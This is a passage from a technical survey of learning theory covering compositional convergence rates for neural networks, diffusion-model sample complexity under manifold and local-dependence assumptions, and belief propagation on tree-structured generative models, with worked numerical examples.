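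In the eight-variable tree with Lipschitz parts, every layer has tᵢ = 2 and bᵢ = 1, so the rate is n^(−1/2). If the target is the square root of such a tree's output, the square root is an extra layer with t = 1 and b = 1/2, which by itself would allow a rate of n^(−1/2). But it also halves the effective smoothness of every layer below, so their rate slows to n^(−1/3). The slowest layer determines the overall rate, which is therefore n^(−1/3).

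| Target of eight variables | Squared error | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/5) | 10^10 |
| Tree of Lipschitz parts | n^(−1/2) | 10^4 |
| Square root of such a tree | n^(−1/3) | 10^6 |
| Sum of eight Lipschitz functions of one variable | n^(−2/3) | 10^3 |

In the last row, the final layer adds eight numbers and so has eight inputs, but it does not slow the rate because addition is infinitely smooth.

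These counts leave out constants and logarithms, which can change them greatly. Schmidt-Hieber's bound includes a factor of order (log n)³, which, with natural logarithms, raises the requirement for the tree from 10^4 examples to about 7 × 10^12. Schmidt-Hieber considers the logarithms a likely artefact of the proof, and proves a lower bound without them for all methods, under mild conditions that the tree satisfies. The exponent of n is therefore exact, but the number of examples needed for a given accuracy remains very uncertain.

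Methods that combine fixed functions cannot exploit the composition in the same way. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness s, Schmidt-Hieber proves that estimators built from a standard wavelet basis, a fixed set of localised waves, cannot converge faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The network's rate is n^(−2s/(2s+1)). With s = 1 and eight variables, reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least 10^10 examples with wavelets and about 1,000 with the network, again ignoring constants.

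### From sparse to fully connected networks

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers networks in which most weights are zero. It specifies how many weights are non-zero but not which ones, so fitting such a network would also require finding their positions. Ordinary networks are fully connected, and a fully connected layer of width H has about H² weights. The extra weights increase the estimation error unless the network is narrow.

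Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, proved that fully connected ReLU networks reach the same compositional rate without sparsity, up to logarithmic factors, if all the parts are Lipschitz. The network can have about log n layers and a width that grows with n, or a fixed width and a depth that grows with n. The constants are large, since each Lipschitz part of two variables contributes a factor of 1,024 to the required width, though Kohler and Langer did not try to make them small.

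*New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) improves an analysis by Farrell and colleagues, which gave fully connected networks a rate of n^(−s/(s+d)) for general s-smooth targets instead of the optimal n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Their rate was slower because they converted a sparse network into a fully connected one. The sparse network's width was proportional to k^d, the number of cells in a grid, and full connection made the number of weights proportional to the square of that width. Tang splits the variables into two halves. Each local function on the grid is a product of a function of the first half and a function of the second, so each half needs a width of only about k^(d/2). The roughly k^d weights between the two groups then hold the coefficients.

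For compositions whose parts have at most t inputs and s bounded derivatives, Tang obtains an error bound of order n^(−2s/(2s+t)), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as n grows, whereas Kohler and Langer bound the average error. The constant in Tang's bound depends on d only through the number of parts. Tang cautions that the assumption of a compositional target is often hard to justify in empirical economics.

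These bounds count weights, so they do not cover modern networks, which often have far more weights than training examples. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) instead limit the product K of the norms of the weight matrices and let the network be arbitrarily wide. Their approximation rate depends on the same effective smoothness. For the eight-variable tree with Lipschitz parts, their error bound is of order K^(−1/18), compared with K^(−1/37) for a general Lipschitz function of eight variables. Both exponents are small, partly because the product of norms grows with depth. Ignoring constants, K must be about 10^18 for the bound to guarantee an error of 0.1 on the tree.

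### Every efficiently computable function

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and the number of parts grows at most polynomially with d. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. From this they argue that compositional sparsity is very likely present in all current learning problems and explains why deep networks succeed.

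The proof treats a computation as a circuit. At each step, a computer changes its memory by a rule that involves only a few symbols, so unrolling all the steps gives a network of logic gates with a few inputs each. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a note that lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, restates the result for inputs and outputs with a fixed number of bits. For each choice of precision, there is a circuit of polynomial size whose gates have at most three inputs. A constant number of ReLU units can replace each gate. For example, max(a + b − 1, 0) equals "a and b" when a and b are 0 or 1.

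The theorem is correct but weaker than it may sound. The circuit is different for each precision and can have far more gates than any realistic network has units, since "polynomial" allows 784^5, or about 3 × 10^14. In the theorem, the network also receives each input as separate bits. As a 20-bit number increases from 0 to 1, its last bit flips about a million times, so a network given the number itself must first compute a very rough function to extract the bits. The rates for smooth parts do not apply, because the number of parts grows as the required error shrinks.

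A feasible number of examples can still identify a moderately sized circuit. For a circuit with 784 black-or-white input pixels and a million three-input gates, it takes at most about 68 million bits to specify the wiring and the type of each gate. By the bound for finite families, about 2.4 billion examples keep the average gap between empirical and true risk below 0.1 for all such circuits at once. But a learner would have to search through about 2^68,000,000 circuits.

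Compositional sparsity also does not distinguish tasks that networks learn easily from tasks that they cannot learn. Decrypting a message with a fixed secret key and computing a sparse parity are both efficient computations, and therefore compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept this limit and cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of some fixed polynomial size from examples, assuming that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

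### Rough parts and long compositions

Small parts are of little help if they are rough. An extreme case is the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Every continuous function on the d-dimensional cube has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ Φⱼ(φⱼ₁(x₁) + … + φⱼ_d(x_d)), with j running from 1 to 2d + 1,

where every Φⱼ and φⱼᵢ is a continuous function of one variable. For d = 8, these are 17 outer and 136 inner functions, and the only other operation is addition. If a small number of inputs per part were enough to avoid the curse, every continuous function would avoid it.

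The theorem does not contradict the lower bounds, because the one-variable functions can be extremely rough. Schmidt-Hieber's formula shows how rough they have to be. Suppose one could write every Lipschitz function in this form with one-variable parts whose effective smoothness is at least b, within fixed bounds. Addition does not slow the rate, so a network could learn all Lipschitz functions at the rate n^(−2b/(2b+1)). No method can beat n^(−2/(2+d)), so

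2b/(2b + 1) ≤ 2/(2 + d), which means b ≤ 1/d.

For eight variables, the effective smoothness is at most 1/8. A function with smoothness 1/8 can change by 0.1 when its input changes by 10^(−8). Approximating it to within 0.1 can therefore take about 10^8 steps, the same as the number of units in the shallow network.

Long compositions cause trouble even when every part is Lipschitz. If each of L successive functions has slope at most K, and the network approximates each one to within ε, Poggio bounds the total error by

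L · K^(L−1) · ε.

With K = 1 and L = 3, this is the 3ε found for the tree. With K = 2 and L = 20, it is about 10^7·ε. To guarantee a total error of 0.1, each function must then be accurate to about 10^(−8), and a two-variable Lipschitz part would need about 10^16 units. Exact gates avoid this accumulation only if their inputs are exactly 0 or 1, because their outputs are then exactly 0 or 1 too.

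A compositional explanation of why a particular task is learnable must therefore show that the function is built from small parts, that those parts are reasonably smooth or discrete, and that the composition is short enough to keep errors under control.

### Whether training finds the parts

The compositional rates of Schmidt-Hieber, Kohler and Langer, and Tang assume that training minimises the error on the sample. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also covers training that falls short of this minimum. Let Δ be the average amount by which the training error exceeds the smallest possible value for the chosen class of networks. Once Δ is larger than the statistical rate, the prediction error is proportional to Δ, so extra data cannot make up for a poor fit to the sample. The theorem gives no bound on Δ for gradient descent.

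Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, notes that nobody knows how to compute the exact minimiser in practice, and analyses gradient descent instead. The network consists of many small deep networks in parallel and has more weights than there are training examples. For s-smooth targets, with s at least 1/2, the squared error comes arbitrarily close to the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). This is nearly optimal for general smooth functions, but the exponent depends on the full dimension d. For a Lipschitz target of eight variables, the exponent is −1/5, even if the target is a tree for which exact fitting would give −1/2.

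The reason seems to lie in the method of proof. With this wide network and a suitable random starting point, a good approximation exists close to the initial weights. Kohler adds that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the hidden units learning the parts of a composition, and the network behaves much like a fixed set of random features. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) shows that gradient descent on a randomly pruned network can avoid the curse, but it assumes that the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

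Some compositional targets do have training guarantees. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves that a three-layer network can efficiently learn a family of hierarchical functions of Gaussian inputs. The network is trained one layer at a time, and each layer reduces the effective number of dimensions for the next. Practitioners usually train all layers together, so the result is limited to a simplified training procedure as well as a special family of targets.

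Training data for the parts can also make learning feasible. A gate with three binary inputs has only eight input patterns, so a learner who sees the inputs and output of every gate can fill in each gate's table separately. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there is training data for each of its parts. They conjecture that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps because each step is a simpler function to learn. Researchers do not yet know how many intermediate results a learner needs, or whether stochastic gradient descent can find the parts from inputs and final outputs alone. The same function often has many decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues leave open which of them a network would learn.

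## Generative models of data with few degrees of freedom or local dependence

The results discussed so far restrict the target function and mostly let the inputs fall anywhere. A generative model has no labels to predict. It has to produce new examples from the same distribution as the n it receives, so only structure in the data can make its task feasible. Theorists have mainly assumed either that the data have few degrees of freedom or that each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. Most of the recent results concern diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video.

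### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Let x₀ be a data point with d coordinates and w a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The noisy version of x₀ at time t is

x = a·x₀ + b·w, with a = e^(−t) and b² = 1 − a².

At t = 0 this is the data point itself. At t = 5, a is about 0.007, so x is almost pure noise. Write p_t for the density of x. The score is the gradient ∇log p_t(x), which points in the direction in which noisy data become more likely. With the score, a computer can run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise at t = 5 and takes many small steps of length δ towards t = 0:

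x ← x + δ·(x + 2∇log p_t(x)) + √(2δ)·(fresh noise).

Nobody knows p_t, but the score can be learned from examples. The density p_t is a mixture of Gaussians of variance b², one centred at a·x₀ for each possible data point x₀. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇log p_t(x) = (a·E[x₀ | x] − x)/b²,

where E[x₀ | x] is the average of the data points that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Learning the score is therefore the same task as denoising. Since x − a·x₀ = b·w, the score is also the average of −w/b over all noise that could have led to x. Training takes a data point, adds known noise w, and penalises the squared distance between the network's output and −w/b. The best output under a squared loss is the average, which is the score.

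For a pixel that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the denoised average is tanh(a·x/b²), where x is the noisy value. At t = 0.1, a noisy value of 0.5 most likely came from 1, so the denoised average is 0.99 and the score is about 2.2, which pushes the value up towards 1.

A diffusion model that could fit any function would learn the optimal denoiser for its training set, and running the process backwards would then only reproduce that set. This denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images, and as t approaches 0 nearly all the weight goes to the image nearest the noisy input. A useful model has to learn a smoother score, so its quality depends on which functions the network can represent and on how well n examples determine the right one.

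Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2025), in *Single Hidden Layer Diffusion Models Provably Learn Simple Low-Dimensional Structure*, rely on an earlier guarantee that a small mean squared error in the score leads to good samples, so the remaining problem is to learn the score.

### Why a general density is hard to learn

The packing argument also applies to Lipschitz densities on the unit cube. Each cell of side h gets a tilt instead of a bump, making the density slightly higher in one half than in the other. The tilt cannot be reliably distinguished from sampling noise unless h is at least of order n^(−1/(d+2)), the same threshold as for Lipschitz functions with noisy labels.

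The tilts that the learner misses add up to an error of order n^(−1/(d+2)) in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This is the minimax rate for Lipschitz densities. *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate for densities of smoothness β as n^(−β/(2β+d)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 for a Lipschitz density over 784 pixels takes about 10^786 examples.

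Diffusion models also face the curse of dimensionality. Boffi and colleagues quote a minimax rate of n^(−2/(d+4)) for the squared error in estimating a Lipschitz score. This is slower than the n^(−2/(d+2)) rate for Lipschitz functions because the score is a derivative, which is harder to estimate than the function itself.

### Data on a hidden subspace

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie on or near a surface whose dimension k is much smaller than d. In the simplest case the surface is flat, and each data point is x₀ = Az, where z has k coordinates and A is a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

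The noisy point is x = a·Az + b·w. Its coordinates within the subspace are u = Aᵀx = a·z + b·Aᵀw, and Aᵀw is again standard normal noise, now with k coordinates. So u is simply a noisy version of z. The rest of x, which is x − Au, contains only noise and is independent of u. The density p_t is therefore the density q_t of u times a known Gaussian, and the gradient of its logarithm is

∇log p_t(x) = A·∇log q_t(Aᵀx) − (x − AAᵀx)/b².

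The second term is linear, so the only unknown non-linear part is ∇log q_t, a function of k variables. With 784 pixels and k = 10, the learner has to find ten directions and a function of ten variables, much as in the multi-index models.

If data are known to lie on a flat subspace, finding it doesn't require a neural network, since k linearly independent examples span a subspace of dimension k. The result of Boffi and colleagues is interesting because their method doesn't require knowing the subspace or its dimension. They learn the score with shallow ReLU networks under a cap on the variation norm, the norm associated with the integral version of the Barron class. Two earlier analyses relied on restricting the architecture. One used a network with a linear bottleneck of exactly the right size, and the other limited the number of non-zero weights, which is hard to enforce in training.

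Boffi and colleagues assume that large values of z are about as rare as for a Gaussian, and that the score of the noisy z is Lipschitz at every noise level. The squared error of the learned score is then of order

(poly(d)/n)^(2/(k+5)),

where poly(d) is a fixed power of d. The exponent is close to the best possible one for k variables, 2/(k+4). To bring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the generated distribution below ε², which also keeps the total variation below ε, the bound requires on the order of

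d³·ε^(−(k+5))/ζ

examples. Here ζ is the small time at which the reverse process stops. It can't run all the way to zero, because the linear term in the score grows like 1/b² as the noise disappears.

For d = 784, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10^15 examples even before the division by ζ. With k = 10 it is 5 × 10^23. The bound omits a constant that depends on k in an unspecified way, so neither figure is an estimate of how many examples a network needs. Boffi and colleagues leave open whether the powers of d can be removed. An earlier bound for the bottleneck architecture depends on d only through logarithms, because it also limits the size of the network's outputs.

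The theorem concerns the exact minimiser of the training loss. Finding it is the convex problem that Bach studied, which is NP-hard in the worst case. Gradient descent reaches the minimiser if the network is wide enough, but nobody has a general bound on the width required. The analysis also uses a separate network for each step of the reverse process, and the number of steps grows like d/ε², which is about 78,000 in the example.

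Experiments show the benefit of trained hidden units more directly. Boffi and colleagues placed eight Gaussian clusters on a circle in the plane and embedded the plane in a space of 2 to 64 dimensions. They compared a shallow network of 1,024 trained units with a model of 2,048 fixed random features, which has the same number of trained parameters. All models got worse as the dimension grew, but the random-feature model got worse much faster. At 32 and 64 dimensions it became unstable, and its samples landed outside the plotted area. The shallow network still recovered the clusters reasonably well, and a network with two hidden layers did best, though it also had more parameters. The data are very simple, but the ranking matches the theory's prediction.

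The same method works for some data that fill the whole space. Suppose x₀ is a rotation of z, and z consists of K independent groups of at most k coordinates each. The log density is then a sum over the groups. Adding equal noise in all directions keeps the groups independent, so the score is also a sum of K functions, each of at most k directions. Boffi and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most of order K·(K/n)^(2/(k+5)), ignoring powers of d. If the matrix that maps z to x₀ is not a rotation, the noise destroys the independence. Rescaling the data first so that all directions have equal variance avoids this, but Boffi and colleagues do not work out how errors in the estimated rescaling affect the result.

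### Curved surfaces and one-step generation

As a person turns their head, photographs of their face trace a curved path through the space of pixels, so a flat subspace is a poor model of images. Kwon and colleagues report that Rong Tang and Yun Yang proved that diffusion models are minimax optimal for data on smooth curved surfaces, and that a later analysis improved how the bound depends on d. An earlier bound by Valentin De Bortoli grows exponentially with the diameter of the surface. Another, by Frank Cole and Yulong Lu, has an exponent that does not involve d, but it includes a constant raised to the power d.

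Yakovlev (2026), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in One-Step Flow-Based Generative Models*, extends such guarantees to models that generate a sample in a single step. These models use paths from noise to data, such as (1 − t)·(noise) + t·(data). The average velocity of all paths through each point defines a flow that carries noise to data. An ordinary flow model learns this velocity and follows it in many small steps, while a one-step model learns the flow map, which takes the start of the flow directly to its end. The training loss that Yakovlev studies has one part that fits the velocity and another that penalises the map when its motion disagrees with the velocity at the point it has reached.

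Yakovlev assumes that each data point is g(u) + σ·(noise), where u is uniformly distributed over a k-dimensional cube, g has β bounded derivatives, and σ is at least some positive σ_min. The velocity is then a linear function of the position plus a multiple of a weighted average of g(u) over all u, in which values of g(u) close to the current position get the most weight. This average is an integral over only k variables, however many pixels there are, so a network can approximate it by dividing the k-dimensional cube into cells.

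The resulting error of the learned map, measured by the excess training objective, is of order

n^(−2β/(5β+2k)),

up to logarithms and constants. The generated distribution is then within order n^(−β/(5β+2k)) of the true one in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These are the first rates of this kind for one-step models on curved surfaces, but they are slower than the n^(−2β/(2β+k)) known for the score. With k = 10 and β = 2, an excess error of 0.01 takes about 10^7 examples for the score and 10^15 for the flow map. Yakovlev attributes the difference to the harder task, since the map accumulates the velocity along the whole path.

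The bound grows polynomially with d if σ_min is fixed, but it also contains a factor of exp(C/σ_min⁴) for some constant C. This factor is very large for images close to a surface. Yakovlev scales the surface so that every point lies within distance 1 of the origin. Noise of size σ in each of 784 pixels has a total length of about 28σ, so the data stay near the surface only if σ is well below 1/28. Then 1/σ⁴ exceeds 600,000, and with C = 1 the factor is more than 10^260,000. The theorem therefore shows that d need not appear in the exponent, but it gives no usable sample size for such images. Yakovlev lists the dependence on σ_min as an open problem. The theorem again assumes exact minimisation of the training loss.

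### How many dimensions images have

All of these rates still have k in the exponent, so how useful they are depends on how large k is for real data. k is usually measured from the distances between neighbouring examples. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of examples within distance r of a given one grows like r^k, so doubling r should multiply the count by 2^k.

Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, cite an estimate by Phillip Pope and colleagues that ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, has between 25 and 40 dimensions, far fewer than its images have pixels. In 25 dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 2^25, or about 34 million, so the collection is too small to show even one doubling around a typical image. The estimate therefore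 has to rely on much smaller differences in distance. The twentieth nearest neighbour is only about 13 per cent further away than the nearest one in 25 dimensions, and about 8 per cent further in 40. Such dimension estimates are rough, and I expect sparse samples to bias them downwards.

The main objection to the manifold hypothesis as a full explanation is that the number of examples needed still grows exponentially in k. If a learner only has to divide each of the k coordinates into e ≈ 2.7 cells, which is a very coarse resolution, it needs about e^25 = 7 × 10^10 examples at the low end of the estimate of k and e^40 = 2 × 10^17 at the high end. An intrinsic dimension of 50 would require 5 × 10^21. ImageNet has about 10^7 images. The bound of Boffi and colleagues for ε = 0.1 is far larger, at 10^30 examples for k = 25 even without the powers of d.

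Larger pictures make the problem worse because independent degrees of freedom add up. A street scene with ten objects, each with ten adjustable quantities, has a hundred degrees of freedom. Vandermeulen and colleagues similarly note that two independent pixels fill a whole rectangle of possible values, so they cannot lie on a curve. But a learner can also use independence, which is itself a kind of structure.

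### Local dependence

A Markov random field describes which variables depend on each other directly. It is a graph with one node per variable. If every path between two groups of nodes passes through a third group, the first two groups are independent once the values of the third are known. For three variables in a chain, x – y – z, knowing y makes x and z independent, so the density factorises:

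p(x, y, z) = p(y)·p(x | y)·p(z | y).

The learner needs only functions of two variables. With ten possible values per variable, a chain of 784 variables needs 783 tables of 100 entries, or 78,300 numbers, while a general table over all 784 variables has 10^784 entries.

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem extends this to any graph. A positive density with this independence property is a product of functions, one for each maximal clique. A maximal clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another, with no other node connected to all of them. The size r of the largest clique replaces the dimension.

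For images, Vandermeulen and colleagues connect each pixel to all pixels at most t steps away, counting diagonal moves as single steps. Any block of (t + 1) × (t + 1) pixels is then a clique, so r = (t + 1)², whatever the size of the image. In the published version, Vandermeulen and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with a squared loss learns a Lipschitz density of this kind with an error of order

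n^(−1/((t+1)²+4)),

up to logarithms. For sequences such as audio or text, the rate is n^(−1/(t+5)). The error here is the integral of |p − p̂|, which is twice the total variation. The best possible rate for images is slightly faster, n^(−1/((t+1)²+2)), but the only method that they show to reach it is computationally intractable. The table gives the number of examples for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

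| Reach t | Largest clique | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 9 | 10^13 | 10^11 |
| 3 | 16 | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| 6 | 49 | 10^53 | 10^51 |

The number of pixels affects the constant but not the exponent. In the proof by Vandermeulen and colleagues, the error of the product is at most C^(N−1) times the sum of the errors of the factors, where N is the number of cliques and C bounds the size of each factor. A 28 × 28 image with t = 2 has 26 × 26 = 676 cliques, so with C = 2 the bound contains a factor of 2^675, or about 10^203. Some growth is unavoidable because the errors of an image's independent parts accumulate, but this exponential growth may only be a weakness of the proof.

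The network also multiplies the outputs of many small networks, one per clique, so its designer has to know the graph. Training requires the integral of the squared estimate over the whole cube, which Vandermeulen and colleagues propose to approximate with random points. In 784 dimensions, almost all random points look like static, and a good density estimate is close to zero there, so this approximation would probably be very noisy. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, by the same team, covers arbitrary graphs with a different measure of complexity, graph resilience. Kwon and colleagues note that this measure can be much larger than the size of the largest clique, for example when the graph is a tree.

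### How far dependence reaches in images

The rates are useful only if t is small. In the 2024 version, Vandermeulen and colleagues compared the grey values of pairs of pixels in 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The values of adjacent pixels lay close to a diagonal line, and those of distant pixels were scattered. Among images in which one neighbour of the first pixel had a value near its median, the first pixel and another pixel four columns away appeared almost independent. They found similar patterns in COCO, a collection of larger photographs, and concluded that t = 2 is a conservative model of CIFAR-10, which would give an effective dimension of 9 instead of 1,024. The 2025 version also reports evidence that t is often a small constant.

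The plots are fairly weak evidence. The theorem requires a whole region of an image to be independent of everything outside a surrounding frame of pixels, given that frame. The plots only compare two pixels at a time, with a third fixed near a single value. Independence given one pixel also does not guarantee independence given several. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but given whether they match, one determines the other.

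Larger structures are the more serious difficulty. For a 640 × 427 photograph of a cat, Vandermeulen and colleagues themselves consider a one-pixel frame too narrow to predict the missing face, and prefer a 12-pixel frame, which they associate with t = 6. The largest clique then has 49 pixels, more than the estimated intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, and the table gives 10^53 as the number of examples needed. Text has the same problem, because a pronoun can refer to a name a hundred words earlier, and t = 100 gives a rate of n^(−1/105).

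Vandermeulen and colleagues suggest that the two assumptions complement each other, with nearby pixels close to a low-dimensional surface and distant ones nearly independent. This is plausible, given the finding they cite that patches of 3 × 3 pixels concentrate near a two-dimensional surface. If this held for the nine-pixel cliques at t = 2, the exponent might involve 2 instead of 9. But their theorem does not cover the combination, because it requires a density that is positive everywhere on the cube.

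### Diffusion models for densities that factorise

Kwon and colleagues show that a diffusion model can exploit a factorisation without knowing it. They assume that the density is a product of functions, each of at most r variables and with smoothness β. The total variation error is then of order

n^(−β/(2β+r)),

up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate. The design of the network depends on the ratio β/r but not on which variables belong together. The result covers Markov random fields and also Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends on a few parents.

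The proof is difficult because noise destroys the factorisation. In the chain x – y – z, a noisy copy of y loses some of the information that connects x and z, so noisy copies of x and z remain dependent even when the noisy y is known. The score at each pixel can therefore depend on the whole image, and its formula contains an integral over all d variables. Kwon and colleagues approximate this integral with a network that reuses a small set of weights many times, as convolutional networks do on a smaller scale.

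The number of distinct weights is modest, about 1,000 times a power of log n for r = 2, β = 1 and a million examples. But the theorem allows the network's width to grow like n^(r(d+1)/(2β+r)), which is 10^2355 units for images with 784 pixels. The error bound also contains the factor (log n)^(2d+2β+1), about 10^1791 in this example. Kwon and colleagues treat d as fixed, so these numbers don't contradict their theorem, but the rate is of little use for images of realistic size. They also assume, purely for technical convenience, that the density stays above a positive constant on the whole cube. In parallel work, Jianqing Fan and colleagues obtain the same rate with fully connected networks.

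*CINDES* (2025) calls the network of one rate-optimal diffusion estimator computationally intractable and instead turns density estimation into classification. A classifier trained to separate real data from samples of a known density learns the ratio of the two densities. If the known density is uniform, the logarithm of this ratio is log p, a sum of functions of at most r variables. Deep networks learn compositional functions of this kind at a fast rate when training succeeds.

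### Approximating the score by unrolling an inference algorithm

Song Mei and Yuchen Wu, in *Deep Networks as Denoising Algorithms* (2023), found a way to avoid enormous networks for some of these models. The score is a denoised average, and statisticians already have fast algorithms for approximating such averages. If each step of the algorithm is simple, a deep network can carry out one step per layer. This argument depends little on smoothness.

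The Ising model shows how this works. Each of d pixels is 1 or −1, and an image z has a probability proportional to exp(½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where a positive coupling Jᵢⱼ favours equal values at pixels i and j. Given a noisy image x, a standard approximation to the average value vᵢ of pixel i satisfies

vᵢ = tanh(a·xᵢ/b² + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼvⱼ).

The first term is the evidence from the pixel itself, as in the single-pixel example, and the sum adds the evidence from its neighbours. The algorithm starts with all vᵢ at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so if no eigenvalue of J exceeds 1/2 in absolute value, each repetition at least halves the distance to the solution. Twenty repetitions reduce it by a factor of at least a million.

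A network can carry out this procedure with one layer per repetition and one tanh unit, or a few ReLU units, per pixel. For 784 pixels and twenty repetitions, this takes 15,680 tanh units, and all the layers can share the same 784 × 784 matrix of couplings. The number of parameters and the number of examples needed to estimate them both grow polynomially with d. Mei and Wu prove such bounds for Ising models, for some models with hidden variables and for sparse coding, in which each data point combines a few elements from a fixed dictionary.

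The result holds only under certain conditions on the distribution. The iteration above converges reliably only when the couplings are weak, which excludes images in which large regions change together. The formula is also an approximation, and Mei and Wu use a corrected version of it. Any error in the inference algorithm remains in the final bound, and neither a larger network nor more data removes it. Like most results here, the bound on the number of examples assumes that training finds the best network.

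Inference on trees is both fast and exact with belief propagation. Trees also have the smallest possible cliques, with r = 2, so if the data include every node, the best possible rate for Lipschitz densities is n^(−1/4). In a hierarchical model of images or text, however, the data include only the leaves. Two distant leaves usually remain dependent even when all the other leaves are known, because those leaves do not fully determine the hidden nodes that connect them. The d visible variables may then form a single clique, in which case the rates for local dependence give no improvement, even though the process that produced the data is simple.

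## Tree-structured generative models and belief propagation

A hierarchical generative model produces data in stages, along a tree of random variables. It first draws a value for the root, which might be the class of an image. Given that value, it draws values for the root's children, then for their children, and so on down to the leaves, which are the observed data. The variables between the root and the leaves are hidden. The rates for local dependence do not help here, but prediction still takes little computation because of the tree structure.

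In the simplest case, every node has m children, each variable takes one of S values, and the tree has L levels below the root, so it has d = m^L leaves. The probability of a child's value depends only on the parent's value, the level, and the child's place among its siblings. A 32 × 32 picture whose pixels are black or white fits a tree with m = 4 and L = 5, because each level divides a square into quarters. Apart from the class frequencies, this model has 80 parameters, in 5 × 4 tables of 4 transition probabilities each. A table listing the class of every possible picture would have 2^1024, or about 10^308, entries.

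Probabilists call this model a broadcast process on a tree. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) traces its mathematics to the 1960s, and the practice of drawing sentences as trees to nineteenth-century grammar books. The idea entered the theory of deep learning in 2016, when *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* argued that data often come from a chain of random steps, which a learner has to reverse. The same year, Mossel's *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* borrowed tree models from evolutionary biology, where the nodes are species.

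*A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018) applied the idea to images. In its model, the label generates a small picture whose "pixels" are categories such as sky or grass. Each category generates a patch of a larger picture made of edges and corners, and the last step produces the actual pixel values. A toy version with three levels can generate about 10^55 different pictures of nine digits.

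### Computing the class with messages

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the leaves is proportional to the frequency of the class times the probability that the class produces those leaves. The second factor is a sum over all possible values of the hidden variables. The picture model has 340 hidden variables below the root, so the sum has 2^340, or about 10^102, terms.

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl published in 1982, does the sum one node at a time. Let B_v(s) be the probability of all the observed leaves below node v if v has the value s. Each child c sends its parent a message, the probability of the leaves below c if the parent has the value s:

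M_c(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) · B_c(a).

Once the value s of node v is fixed, the subtrees rooted at its children are independent, so B_v(s) is the product of the children's messages. For an observed leaf, B is 1 for the observed value and 0 for all others. The algorithm works from the leaves up, and at the root it multiplies B by the class frequencies and rescales the result to sum to 1. For the picture model, which has 1,364 edges, this takes about 7,500 multiplications.

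A second pass, from the root down, gives the probabilities of every hidden variable and every missing or noisy leaf. Both passes are exact, and the computation they need grows only linearly with the size of the tree (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024, *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*).

### A tree with four leaves

Let the root y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, with two children, A and B. A has the leaves x₁ and x₂, and B has the leaves x₃ and x₄. Each node below the root copies its parent with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise. An observer sees only the leaves, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added, and the noisy values are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and −0.2.

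With two possible values, a message can be a single number, the odds of 1 against −1. A noisy value z gives its leaf odds of e^(2z), the ratio of two Gaussian densities. The four leaves therefore start with odds of 11.0, 11.0, 11.0 and 0.67. If a child has odds r, its message to the parent is

(0.8r + 0.2)/(0.2r + 0.8),

which always lies between 1/4 and 4, because an unreliable copy can't provide strong evidence.

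The upward pass takes three steps:

- The leaves send the messages 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 0.79.
- A multiplies its two messages and gets 9.01, and B gets 2.37. They send the root 2.85 and 1.64.
- The root multiplies these and gets 4.68, so the probability that y = 1 is 4.68/5.68, or 0.82.

In the downward pass, each node receives a message summarizing the evidence from the rest of the tree. The root's message to B must exclude B's own evidence, which B would otherwise count twice. The root therefore divides its odds of 4.68 by B's message of 1.64 to get 2.85, which becomes 1.81 after the edge. B multiplies this by its own odds of 2.37 to get 4.28. For its message to x₄, B divides out the 0.79 it received from x₄ to get 5.43, which becomes 2.41 after the edge. Multiplying by the leaf's own odds of 0.67 gives 1.62. The denoised value is the average of 1 and −1 under these odds, (1.62 − 1)/(1.62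 + 1), or 0.24.

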